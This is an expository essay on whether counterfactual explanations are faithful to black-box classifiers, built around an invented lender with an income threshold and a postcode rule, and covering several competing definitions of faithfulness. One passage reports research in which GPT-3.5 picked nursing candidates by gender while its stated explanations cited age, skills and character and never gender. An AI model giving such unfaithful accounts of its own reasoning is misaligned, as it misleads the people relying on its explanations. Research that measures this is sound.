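# Whether counterfactual explanations are faithful to an unknown or black-box classifier

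## Counterfactual explanations and the kinds of access to a classifier

A classifier is a function f that takes a description of a case and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as loan approved or refused, or tumour benign or malignant. Many classifiers first compute a number, the score, and then assign the class according to whether the score reaches a threshold. If each possible input is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the decision boundary is the surface where the class changes. A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single decision by giving a changed input x′, usually close to the original input x, that lies across this boundary and so receives a different class.

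Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got one with an income of £45,000. Martens and Provost had already explained document classifiers in much the same way, by finding words whose removal stopped a web page from being classified as adult content. The philosophy behind the idea is older. As Freiesleben (2020) recounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Lewis admitted that the notion of closeness between worlds was the weak part of his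 account. Machine learning replaces it with a distance function, which has the same weakness.

### A lender with two rules

An invented lender scores applicants by income minus half of debt, both in thousands. It approves anyone who scores at least 40, and anyone who lives in postcode A, whatever their score. An applicant in postcode B with an income of 38 and a debt of 4 scores 36, so the lender refuses her. For people in postcode B, the decision boundary is the line where income equals 40 plus half of debt. There is no boundary within postcode A, because everyone there gets a loan.

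Three changes might get her the loan. With an income of 42 she would score exactly 40 and get it. Clearing her debt would bring her only to 38, so the lender would still refuse. Moving to postcode A would get her the loan with no change to her finances. Only the first and third changes have validity, which means that the classifier gives x′ the desired class. Anyone who can run the classifier can check a change's validity with one query (one run on a chosen input). *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that this is easier than establishing causes in nature, because one can change the system's inputs and observe the output.

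Researchers usually want more than validity. Minimality means that no valid counterfactual lies closer to x under the chosen distance. Plausibility means that x′ looks like a real member of the target class, which a twelve-year-old with a master's degree would not. Recourse is what a person can do to obtain the desired decision, and a counterfactual can easily have the other properties without offering it. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give the example of advice to become ten years younger. They also point out that all such advice depends on the lender still using the same classifier when the applicant returns.

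These properties conflict with each other. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) describes many of the usual measures as unaligned or even contradictory, and finds no clear guidelines for using any single measure except the validity check. He also reports that even very similar methods can return significantly different counterfactuals.

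### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

Stated plainly, the task is to minimise the distance from x to x′ subject to the classifier giving x′ the other class. Wachter and colleagues turned it into a form that standard optimisation software can handle:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

f(x′) is the score of the changed input, and y′ is the desired score. The squared difference between them is the loss for missing the target, and it is zero only when x′ reaches the target. The term d(x, x′) is the distance from the original input, and λ sets how heavily a miss counts relative to that distance. Taken literally, maximising over λ makes the penalty for any miss infinite. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solved for x′, raised λ, and repeated until the score was close enough to the target. The procedure resembles training a neural network, except that it holds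 the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, they started it from several random points and kept the best result.

The lender example shows how λ affects the answer. If the target score is 40, only income varies, and income differences are divided by 8, setting the derivative to zero gives an income of 42 − 1/(16λ). This is 41.375 when λ is 0.1, about 41.94 when λ is 1, and about 41.99 when λ is 10. The lender would refuse all three. The search approaches the boundary from the refusal side, so someone has to move the answer across it and run the classifier once to confirm the result.

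Another problem arises when the score is a probability and the target is 1, because the squared loss keeps pushing the score of x′ well past the threshold of 0.5. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, instead used a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the score exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin.

The distance matters at least as much as the loss. Wachter and colleagues recommended adding up the absolute differences in each feature, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the feature's values from their median. A change of 4,000 in income then counts for more when most people earn about the same than when incomes vary widely. Adding absolute rather than squared differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation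 shorter.

The choice of distance can change the counterfactual even when the network stays the same. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The experiment compared several distances for finding what would bring a student's prediction to the average. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the ordinary squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. The MAD-weighted distance left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, the squared distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6.

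For categorical features such as postcode, Mothilal and colleagues count a changed category as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023), in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, evaluate counterfactuals with the same mixed distance, which adds the average of these zeros and ones to the average of the MAD-weighted differences over the numerical features. For the refused applicant, three valid counterfactuals have the following distances under three assumptions about how much incomes and debts vary among the lender's customers.

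| MAD of income | MAD of debt | Income 42 | Income 40, debt cleared | Postcode A | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 | Income alone |
| 8 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 1 | Income and debt |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Postcode |

The lender's rule and the applicant are the same in every row, but the other customers differ, and this changes which counterfactual is "nearest". If one instead counts changed features, as Guidotti and Ruggieri do when they define minimality, changing only her income ties with changing only her postcode, at one change each. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types of counterfactual in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, but they report that existing work typically defines a counterfactual as the closest alternative input with a different outcome, and that explanation methods define closeness differently. For this applicant,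 the definition of closeness determines whether the explanation cites her income or her postcode.

### Why the box could stay closed

Wachter and colleagues were writing about a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation. They saw four barriers to a right that required opening up the system. First, the GDPR contained no legally binding right of this kind. Second, even a binding right would cover only fully automated decisions with serious effects. Third, the workings of a complex system are hard to explain, and may mean little to a layperson once explained. Fourth, the classifier's owner has reasons to keep it hidden, including trade secrets, other people's privacy and the fear that applicants will game the system.

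"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives three reasons a person might want an explanation: to understand why the decision came out as it did, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change for a better result next time. Wachter and colleagues argue that none of these depends on the classifier's internal logic. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on external facts about the person, and leaves out the classifier's internal state. Even their small law-school network had 941 weights, and a list of them would not have helped anyone.

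The law on the first point has since developed. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that whoever runs such a system must describe the procedure and principles it actually applies, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which comes close to asking for a counterfactual.

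What people can find out about a classifier depends on their role. The 2017 method hides the classifier's internals from the applicant, but the program that computes her explanation uses the classifier's gradients, so Verma and colleagues list it among the methods that need them. Mothilal and colleagues, whose method also needs gradients, call the model a black box "to end users".

### From full internals to a sentence in a letter

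Full access to the classifier's internals is the most favourable position. For decision trees and for linear or piecewise linear models, a solver can work through the model's structure and guarantee its answer. Someone with the lender's code would see the words "or postcode A" in it.

Someone with access only to the gradients knows how the score responds to a small change in each input. For the refused applicant, the score rises by 1 for each extra thousand of income and falls by 0.5 for each extra thousand of debt. This is enough to guide a search towards a score of 40, but it does not reveal the postcode rule, which does not affect the score.

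Some classifiers return only scores. A query at an income of 39 returns 37, one at 40 returns 38, and the differences recover the same slopes but require more queries. Methods for this setting include genetic algorithms and other gradient-free searches. Verma and colleagues group this setting with classifiers that return only class labels, under access to the prediction function only, but the two are worth separating because a score also shows how far an input still is from the decision threshold.

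Labels alone don't show how close an input is to the boundary. The lender gives the same refusal at 39, 41 and 41.9. A search can still narrow down the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a refusal and an approval. If 38 fails and 46 succeeds, the next query is 42, which succeeds, then 40, which fails, and so on. With many features this takes many queries, and proving that no nearer counterfactual exists takes even more. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) describes a bank that uses another company's loan model, sees only approvals and refusals, and may have to pay for each query. Its method fits a surrogate, a second model that imitates the classifier, to the answers received so far, and uses it to pick the query likely to bring the most improvement.

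Sometimes an investigator has only a record of past decisions. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) reexamined an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup, which had collected listings but could not run the ranking system on its own inputs. They find that regulators are in a similar position under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, which lets them see test data and outputs but does not always let them obtain new predictions. The paper's co-authors include Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who now count counterfactuals among the methods that need either a model's internals or many artificial queries. A record can still contain a valid counterfactual. If the lender once approved someone in postcode B with an income of 43 and a debt of 6, that case can serve as a counterfactual for the refused applicant without any new query, though it is unlikely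 to be the nearest one.

The applicant usually has less access than in any of these cases. The owner gives her an explanation chosen using a method and a distance measure she does not know, and she can test it only by applying again.

### Two ways for a classifier to be unknown

The term "black box" is ambiguous. Guidotti and Ruggieri apply it to any classifier whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for humans to interpret, which leaves open whether the observer can run it. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) uses it for a model that one can query for input-output pairs without seeing its architecture or weights. A bank that rents a loan model has a black box in the survey's narrower sense, while a refused applicant, who can neither inspect nor run the model, faces an unknown classifier instead.

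Anyone who can query a classifier can settle whether a counterfactual such as "with an income of 42 you would have been approved" is true by running that input once, even if the classifier's internals are opaque. Without query access, the same statement is a prediction or testimony, unless a past decision covers exactly that case.

If the applicant could run the test and it confirmed the statement, she would probably still read more into the statement than the test had shown. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes two such readings, either of which may be wrong for a complex model. One is that an increase larger than the one named would also work, and the other is that the explanation will stay valid if other features change in the meantime. At this lender, a larger increase would also work, but the explanation can fail if other features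 change. If her debt grows from 4 to 6 while she raises her income to 42, she scores 39 and the lender refuses her again.

The statement about the applicant's income is true, but it would not lead her to suspect that people in postcode A get loans on any income. Wachter and colleagues warned that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant to the decision. A valid counterfactual may therefore not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the classifier decides, although faithfulness has several competing definitions.

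## What it means for an explanation to reflect how the classifier decides

If an explanation is faithful whenever its claims about the classifier are true, then every valid counterfactual is faithful. The only claim in such an explanation is that the classifier gives x′ the other class, and running the classifier once on x′ confirms this.

Two papers come close to this position. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes an explanation system called FAX and calls a tool "inherently faithful" if running the model is enough to show whether the tool's output is true. A check of whether a proposed counterfactual changes the decision meets this standard. Methods that score the importance of features do not, because they rely on intermediate calculations that may be wrong about the model. But the checks that meet the standard answer only narrow questions, so FAX uses the richer methods to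 propose claims and then runs the model to test them. According to *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), valid counterfactuals always have "full local fidelity by construction", where fidelity is the agreement between an explanation's predictions and the classifier's. Because many distinct explanations can lead to the same prediction, the paper considers fidelity insufficient and defines faithfulness as consistency with what the model has learned about the data.

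### What a single query confirms

What a counterfactual implies depends on its wording. "An applicant with an income of 42, a debt of 4 and an address in postcode B would get the loan" is a claim about one input. "The smallest change that would have got you the loan is an income of 42" also implies that no input closer to the applicant would get the loan. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use this wider reading, in which the nearest counterfactual x′ to an input x implies that every point closer to x than x′ has the same class as x.

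For the refused applicant, whether this wider claim is true depends on how distance is measured. It holds when the median absolute deviations are 8 for income and 4 for debt. It fails when the deviation for debt is 40, because an income of 40 with the debt cleared is then closer. The query at 42 returns "approved" in both cases, so its result doesn't show whether the claim holds.

A single query also needs a fully specified input and a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. A classifier that reads a loan form with three fields meets both conditions. A classifier of restaurant reviews is harder to test because many different reviews fit "if the waiter had been polite", and someone has to write one before the classifier can be run on it. Language models also often give different answers to the same question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) collected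 50 responses to each question to estimate how changing the input affects a model's answers.

The most disputed step is inferring that a true explanation is also faithful. A faithful explanation must be true, so telling the applicant that she would have got the loan by clearing her debt would misdescribe the classifier. But many true statements fit her refusal. Incomes of 42, 43 and a million would all have got her the loan. If the form also asked for a first name, which the classifier ignored, then "if you had lived in postcode A and been called Alice, you would have been approved" would be true too, even though it suggests that names matter.

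Requiring minimality would rule out the idle change of name, as would the weaker requirement that every change in x′ be necessary. In this example, checking the weaker requirement takes two more queries, one for each change made without the other. Checking minimality takes far more, because it is a claim about all nearer inputs, so the argument loses the simple check that made it attractive. A defender of the argument can instead stipulate that "faithful" just means "true of the classifier". This definition is coherent, but it makes all valid counterfactuals equally faithful, including the one about Alice, and leaves open which of them reflects how the lender decides.

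### Accuracy about the reasoning process

The most widely cited alternative comes from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They separate this from how convincing the interpretation is to people. (They call that "plausibility", a word with a different meaning for counterfactuals.)

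Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. But they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human judgement nor users' success at a task can measure faithfulness. They worry most about cases like a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

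This leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition, but they found three assumptions behind the tests researchers used. The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. The Prediction Assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions about them, which makes faithfulness a kind of stability. The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg present these as the field's working definitions and leave evaluating them to later work.

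Counterfactuals do fairly well under the Model Assumption. A method that always returns the nearest valid x′, and breaks ties in a fixed way, gives identical explanations for any two classifiers that assign the same classes. A method that follows gradients may give different explanations for two such classifiers, because their scores can rise at different rates and the searches may then stop at different points.

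Two classifiers can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose the lender accepts incomes from 0 to 200 and debts from 0 to 100, in whole thousands, and has 26 postcodes, which makes 527,826 possible applicants. A second lender could run the first lender's rule once on each of them, store the answers in a table, discard the rule, and decide by looking up the applicant's row. The two lenders compute the same function, so no number of queries can tell them apart. (Response times might, but they are not part of the classifier's output.) "With an income of 42 you would have been approved" is true of both lenders, but "The lender subtracted half your debt from your income and compared the result with 40" is true only of the one that kept the rule.

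In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a similar machine that held a conversation by looking up stored replies. He argued that it would lack intelligence however sensible its replies were. For classifiers, the more modest conclusion is that queries can show how the output depends on the input but not what mechanism produces it. If faithfulness means accuracy about the mechanism, queries alone cannot establish it.

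The applicant may not care about this difference, but an engineer would. To raise the lender's threshold from 40 to 45, she would change one number if the classifier used the rule, but 12,625 entries if it used the table. An explanation that wrongly described the table as a rule would mislead her about what she could change.

Jacovi and Goldberg would not treat a single case like this as decisive. They argue that any explanation loses information by simplifying, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They propose instead to assess how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

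### Whether dependence on inputs can explain

On the philosopher James Woodward's influential account of explanation, a counterfactual can explain the classifier's behaviour as well as describe it, even if queries reveal only dependence. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed under interventions on its causes. An intervention is a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. On this view, the applicant's income helps to explain her refusal because setting it to 42 and leaving everything else alone changes the result.

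Woodward's general account of causation suits classifiers unusually well, because an auditor can change one field of a form and leave the rest alone. The auditor also doesn't need Lewis's notion of the closest possible world, because the intervention determines what changes and what stays the same.

*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) connects this tradition to faithfulness. It requires a faithful reconstruction of f to support statements of the form "had A not been the case, B would not have been the case either", where A is also enough for B, other things being equal. The thesis calls a collection of such statements a counterfactual theory, and holds that every deep learning model has one that describes it. The two lenders share a counterfactual theory for changes to their inputs, and differ only under interventions on their internals, such as changing the number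 40.

Some philosophers object that explanation requires mechanisms. Carl Craver argued in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that a model can predict how a phenomenon varies with conditions and still fail to explain it, if it leaves out the parts and activities that produce the phenomenon. A defender of counterfactuals can reply that inputs and outputs are enough to explain why the lender refused this applicant and would have approved someone with a higher income. Craver's requirement seems right for the separate question of how the lender's computer arrives at any decision at all.

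Another objection is that the intervention changes only the classifier's input, so the interventionist case supports claims only about the classifier. Changing the income field from 38 to 42 reveals a cause of the classifier's output, but it doesn't show that a better-paid job would get the applicant the loan, because her debt might grow as well.

### An applicant approved twice over

Counterfactual accounts also have difficulty when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Another applicant has an income of 50, no debt and an address in postcode A. Her score of 50 passes the threshold, and her postcode would have got her the loan whatever her score. If her income falls to 30, the lender still approves her because of her postcode, and if she instead moves to postcode B, it still approves her because of her score. The lender refuses her only if both changes happen.

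On a simple counterfactual test, neither her income nor her postcode explains her approval, although each was enough for it. A valid counterfactual changes both, to an income of 30 and an address in postcode B, but this could wrongly suggest that she needed both advantages. In fact, she got the loan because she had a sufficient score or lived in postcode A. Anyone who can see the rule, or who thinks to query all four combinations, can discover this, but an explanation that lists changed features cannot express the "or".

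This affects how researchers grade explanations. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) propose testing an explanation that names important features by changing those features and running the model. Their score divides validity, the share of cases in which the class changes, by the average distance of the change. For categorical features, they try every combination of the named features' values. If none changes the class, they infer that the features "should be less important", and the case adds nothing to validity. For the twice-approved applicant, an explanation that names her income therefore adds no more to validity than one that names her first name.

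Ge and colleagues also have a softer version of the score, which counts a fall in the probability of the original class even when the class stays the same. It would help with a classifier that adds up evidence from both factors, but not here, because the lender approves people in postcode A regardless of their score.

Woodward's own account handles this case better because its test for an actual cause lets us reset other factors, within limits, before changing the factor in question. With the postcode set to B, lowering the income from 50 to 30 changes the outcome, so income counts as a cause. A similar test shows that the postcode is also a cause. Changing one feature at a time from the applicant's actual situation therefore fails as a test for causes, but this doesn't undermine the broader idea that causes make a difference under intervention.

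### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues ask whether explanations fit the classifications, without referring to reasoning. They treat an explanation system as a classifier f together with a function e that gives each input x an explanation e(x). In their example, a classifier names the habitat in a photograph, and it labels one picture "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency means that other pictures with that explanation should also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency means that any other picture that contains a zebra should get the label too, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree.

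Both are probabilities over μ, the distribution of cases that the classifier meets in practice. Writing z for another case drawn from that distribution, the consistency of the explanation of x is

$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{z\sim\mu}\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid e(z)=e(x)\big)$$

and its sufficiency is

$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{z\sim\mu}\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }z\big).$$

Averaging either quantity over all x gives a figure for the whole system.

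Suppose 100 of the lender's customers score below 40 and 10 of them live in postcode A. The lender explains the 90 refusals with "your score is below 40" and the 10 approvals with "you live in postcode A". Everyone who receives the explanation about the score has been refused, so its consistency is 1. But it also applies to the 10 people in postcode A, who got their loans, so its sufficiency is 0.9. Sufficiency is below 1 because of the postcode rule. If the lender had no customers in postcode A, sufficiency would also be 1, even though the classifier would still contain that rule.

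Dasgupta and colleagues observed this dependence on the population with a classifier that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They split the records into two populations with different shares of high earners and measured the consistency of four explanation methods, one of them based on counterfactuals. Every method's consistency differed between the two populations. Anchors, which gives a rule in terms of feature values, was the most consistent in one population, at 0.934, while SHAP, which divides the score among the features, was the most consistent in the other, at 0.885.

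The measures can identify both reasons the twice-approved applicant gets a loan, which a one-change test misses. "Lives in postcode A" and "has an income of at least 40 and no debt" both have a sufficiency of 1, since everyone who fits either description gets a loan. A counterfactual identifies what was necessary for a decision, so it can miss a sufficient condition when another condition would have produced the same outcome.

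When the explanations are counterfactuals, these definitions give the argument from construction a new form. Suppose there are only two classes and every x′ is valid. Then all inputs that share the same x′ are in the opposite class to x′, so consistency is 1. If x′ is also the nearest valid counterfactual, no closer point has the other class, so sufficiency under the wider reading is 1 too. With income and debt deviations of 8 and 4, the refused applicant's counterfactual therefore scores 1 on both measures. The postcode rule doesn't affect either score, because everyone in postcode A is further from her than the applicant with an income of 42.

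High consistency can also be easy to achieve. Dasgupta and colleagues show that it equals the success rate of someone who sees only a case's explanation and guesses its class by copying the class of a random case with the same explanation. A system that explained every refusal with only the word "refused" would therefore have perfect consistency. Sufficiency rules this out, because Dasgupta and colleagues require that whether an explanation applies to a case depend only on the case itself, not on its class.

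### Ranking causal effects

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, start from causation instead. They study how concepts in a text, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review, affect a classifier's output. The causal effect of changing a concept T from t to t′ is the difference between two average outputs:

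$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(T,t,t')=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(T=t')]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(T=t)]$$

The "do" marks an intervention. It means setting the service to "good" in every review, which can give a different average from picking out the reviews that already praise the service, because those may praise the food as well. An explanation method S, which gives each change C a number, is order-faithful if for any two changes

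$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)]>\mathbb{E}[S(C_2)]\iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1)>\mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2).$$

The numbers can differ from the true effects as long as they rank those effects correctly. Gat and colleagues consider correct ranking necessary for faithfulness but do not claim that it is sufficient.

A set of individually true counterfactuals can fail the condition. Suppose 100 of the lender's customers live in postcode B. Of these, 40 get loans, 50 are refused with scores between 24 and 40, and 10 are refused with scores below 24. With deviations of 8 and 4, the nearest counterfactual changes income for the 50 and postcode for the 10. Ranking the features by how often they appear in these counterfactuals would put income far ahead. But moving everyone to postcode A would turn all 60 refusals into approvals, while adding 16 to everyone's income would turn only 50 of them.

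Gat and colleagues proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof depends on defining an approximate counterfactual as a text whose output equals that of the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. Over many texts these errors cancel, so the estimated effect equals the true effect and the order must be right. This is another guarantee by construction, and it does not show whether texts written by a language model have errors of this kind. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to time series with a weaker assumption, that the average size of the error is small enough relative to the effects. If two true effects are 0.30 and 0.20, estimates that are off by at most 0.04 keep them in order, but errors of 0.06 could reverse them.

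Gat and colleagues used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten each review to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise). The experiment covered 24 changes to these concepts. The classifiers were five language models that predicted a review's star rating. For each review, the researchers ran the classifier on the human rewrite to get a reference effect, then compared it with the effect each explanation method estimated. Some methods had a language model rewrite the review. Others, called matching methods, looked for an existing review that was similar except for the concept in question.

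| Method | Average error, one counterfactual | Average error, ten counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated counterfactuals clearly performed best, and Gat and colleagues called them the state of the art. But the experiment measured the size of the errors and did not score the rankings that order-faithfulness concerns. Its reference effects also came from human rewrites, which are themselves approximations.

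Two of the same researchers later worked on *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the human rewrites with an artificial world whose causal structure the researchers had specified. In one of its three datasets, a candidate's gender affects education and work experience, and the language model GPT-4o turns these facts into a personal statement for a job application. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed the gender, updated education and experience according to the causal structure, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with everything else fixed. They then measured order-faithfulness directly, as the share of comparisons between two changes in which the explanation had the right sign.

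The result reversed the earlier ranking. Generated counterfactuals scored 0.49, about the same as guessing the sign, and only 0.36 on a dataset of medical complaints. The best matching method scored 0.74. Toker and colleagues say generated counterfactuals did well earlier because people and language models both edit a text as little as possible. Methods had therefore scored well on CEBaB for editing the way people do.

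Their finding seriously weakens the claim that generated counterfactuals are faithful in practice, but it depends partly on which effect one wants to know. A statement in which only the gender has changed is a good test of how the classifier responds to stated gender. It scores badly here because the reference effect includes everything that gender changes in the artificial world. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that the matching methods also had an advantage, because the retrieved texts came from that same world. A minimal edit and a full causal counterfactual can both yield true statements about the classifier while ranking its concepts differently.

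### What the income counterfactual leaves out

The income counterfactual is true, but it leaves out the applicant's postcode, which was as much a cause of the refusal as her income.

Under Matton and colleagues' definition, this omission makes an explanation less faithful. They study the explanations that language models give for their own answers, and they take an explanation to imply that whatever it leaves out had no influence. For each concept in a question, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite it. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two. In a simplified version for the refused applicant, a feature has an effect of 1 if changing it alone can get her the loan, and 0 otherwise. Income and postcode then have effects of 1, and debt has an effect of 0. An explanation that cites only income has a correlation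 of 0.5 with these effects, and one that cites both income and postcode has a correlation of 1.

In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. In a broader test on 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure of their order.

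*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) uses a simpler check. An editing program inserts words that change the model's prediction, and the explanation of the new prediction should mention at least one of them. A lender would fail this check if it approved the applicant after she moved to postcode A but explained the approval by saying that her finances were sound. Matton and colleagues object that the check examines the explanation given after the edit, which may be more or less faithful than the explanation of the original decision.

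Whether the refused applicant's explanation fails by these standards depends on what omitting her postcode implies. When a language model lists its reasons, the list seems complete. A counterfactual doesn't have to give that impression, and Wachter and colleagues warned against reading counterfactuals as complete. If the lender wrote "one way to have been approved is an income of 42, and there may be others", the statement would no longer imply that her postcode was irrelevant, but it would still not reveal the postcode rule.

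## What can be proved by querying the classifier

A counterfactual can support several claims about a classifier, and some take far more queries to check than others. The table lists four claims that bear on the refused applicant, who has an income of 38, a debt of 4 and an address in postcode B. As before, incomes run from 0 to 200 and debts from 0 to 100, in whole thousands, and there are 26 postcodes. The query counts assume that the person checking knows she was refused but knows nothing about the lender's rule.

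| Claim | Queries needed to prove it |
|---|---|
| With an income of 42, she would have got the loan | 1 |
| No input closer to hers would have got the loan | 12 |
| An income of 42 gets anyone the loan, whatever their debt and postcode | 2,626 |
| An address in postcode A gets anyone the loan, whatever their income and debt | 20,301 |

The figure of 12 depends on assumed deviations of 8 for income and 4 for debt. A single query in postcode B with a debt of 6 refutes the claim that an income of 42 is enough for anyone. The claim about postcode A is true, and she would learn the most about the lender from it, but proving it takes the most queries.

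### Running the classifier before accepting an explanation

Validity is easy enough to check that an explanation system such as FAX can check it every time. FAX splits a draft written by a language model into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each doubtful one. Suppose one claim is that a game-playing agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. It keeps claims that pass their tests and omits or hedges those whose tests are inconclusive.

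*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* tested the system on 41 questions about three agents that play Crafter, a survival game. Each agent picks an action in each game state, much as a classifier picks a class. One agent had learned to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the agent would do in altered scenes, and the explanation's score was based on how many matched the agent's actual choices.

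FAX's explanations scored 0.46, against 0.20 for the best competing system. FAX scored 0.17 without the tests and 0.18 when it reflected on its draft instead of testing it, so rewriting alone did not help. The experiment did not include a version that ran the agent equally often without targeting particular claims, so some of the gain may come just from seeing more of the agent's behaviour. The tests also increased the number of tokens (units of text) the language model processed per question from about 15,000 to 39,000.

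The tests made no such difference on three standard datasets about diabetes, reoffending and credit. FAX scored 0.70 and the version without tests scored 0.71, while guessing would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, apparently because general knowledge about diabetes or credit was enough to predict the classifier's outputs. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell, while FAX scored 0.71. An explanation can therefore predict a classifier's outputs well without containing any information obtained from the classifier.

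Even in the game, more than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations failed, possibly because each test covers one altered scene and the predictions concern others. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* cautions that a counterfactual that passes the test does not prove a unique cause or a stable rule.

### A change that works here and a change that works everywhere

Amgoud and Cooper make this gap precise with a classifier that decides where to take a friend at the weekend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

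| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

On a freezing day, the classifier chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading, but it would choose the mountain if the friend liked skiing. "Skiing" is therefore a weakly valid explanation, because changing only that value in this input changes the decision. An explanation is strongly valid if no input containing the new value gets the original class. "Skiing" is not strongly valid, because the classifier still chooses the cinema for a friend who likes skiing on a mild day. "Hot" is, because the classifier chooses the beach for everyone on a hot day.

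For the refused applicant, an income of 42 has only weak validity. An address in postcode A has strong validity. An income of 90 does too, because the score is still 40 even with the maximum debt of 100.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an explanation, mention only values that differ from the original input, and guarantee strong validity. Suppose the lender instead approves only people who have a job and live in postcode B, one of three postcodes, and it refuses a woman in postcode B who has no job. "With a job, you would have been approved" is true of her, but a job alone does not guarantee approval, because the lender refuses people with jobs in the other two postcodes. Only "with a job and an address in postcode B" guarantees approval, but she already lives there, so this explanation includes a value that does not differ from her original input.

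Every method therefore has to give up some property, and nearly all existing methods give up strong validity. Amgoud and Cooper show that every method that returns the closest input with a different class lacks it, whatever distance the method uses. Giving up strong validity is reasonable when the goal is to tell one person what would have changed her decision. It becomes a problem when she treats the explanation as a rule and passes it on to a friend with more debt, for whom it may not hold.

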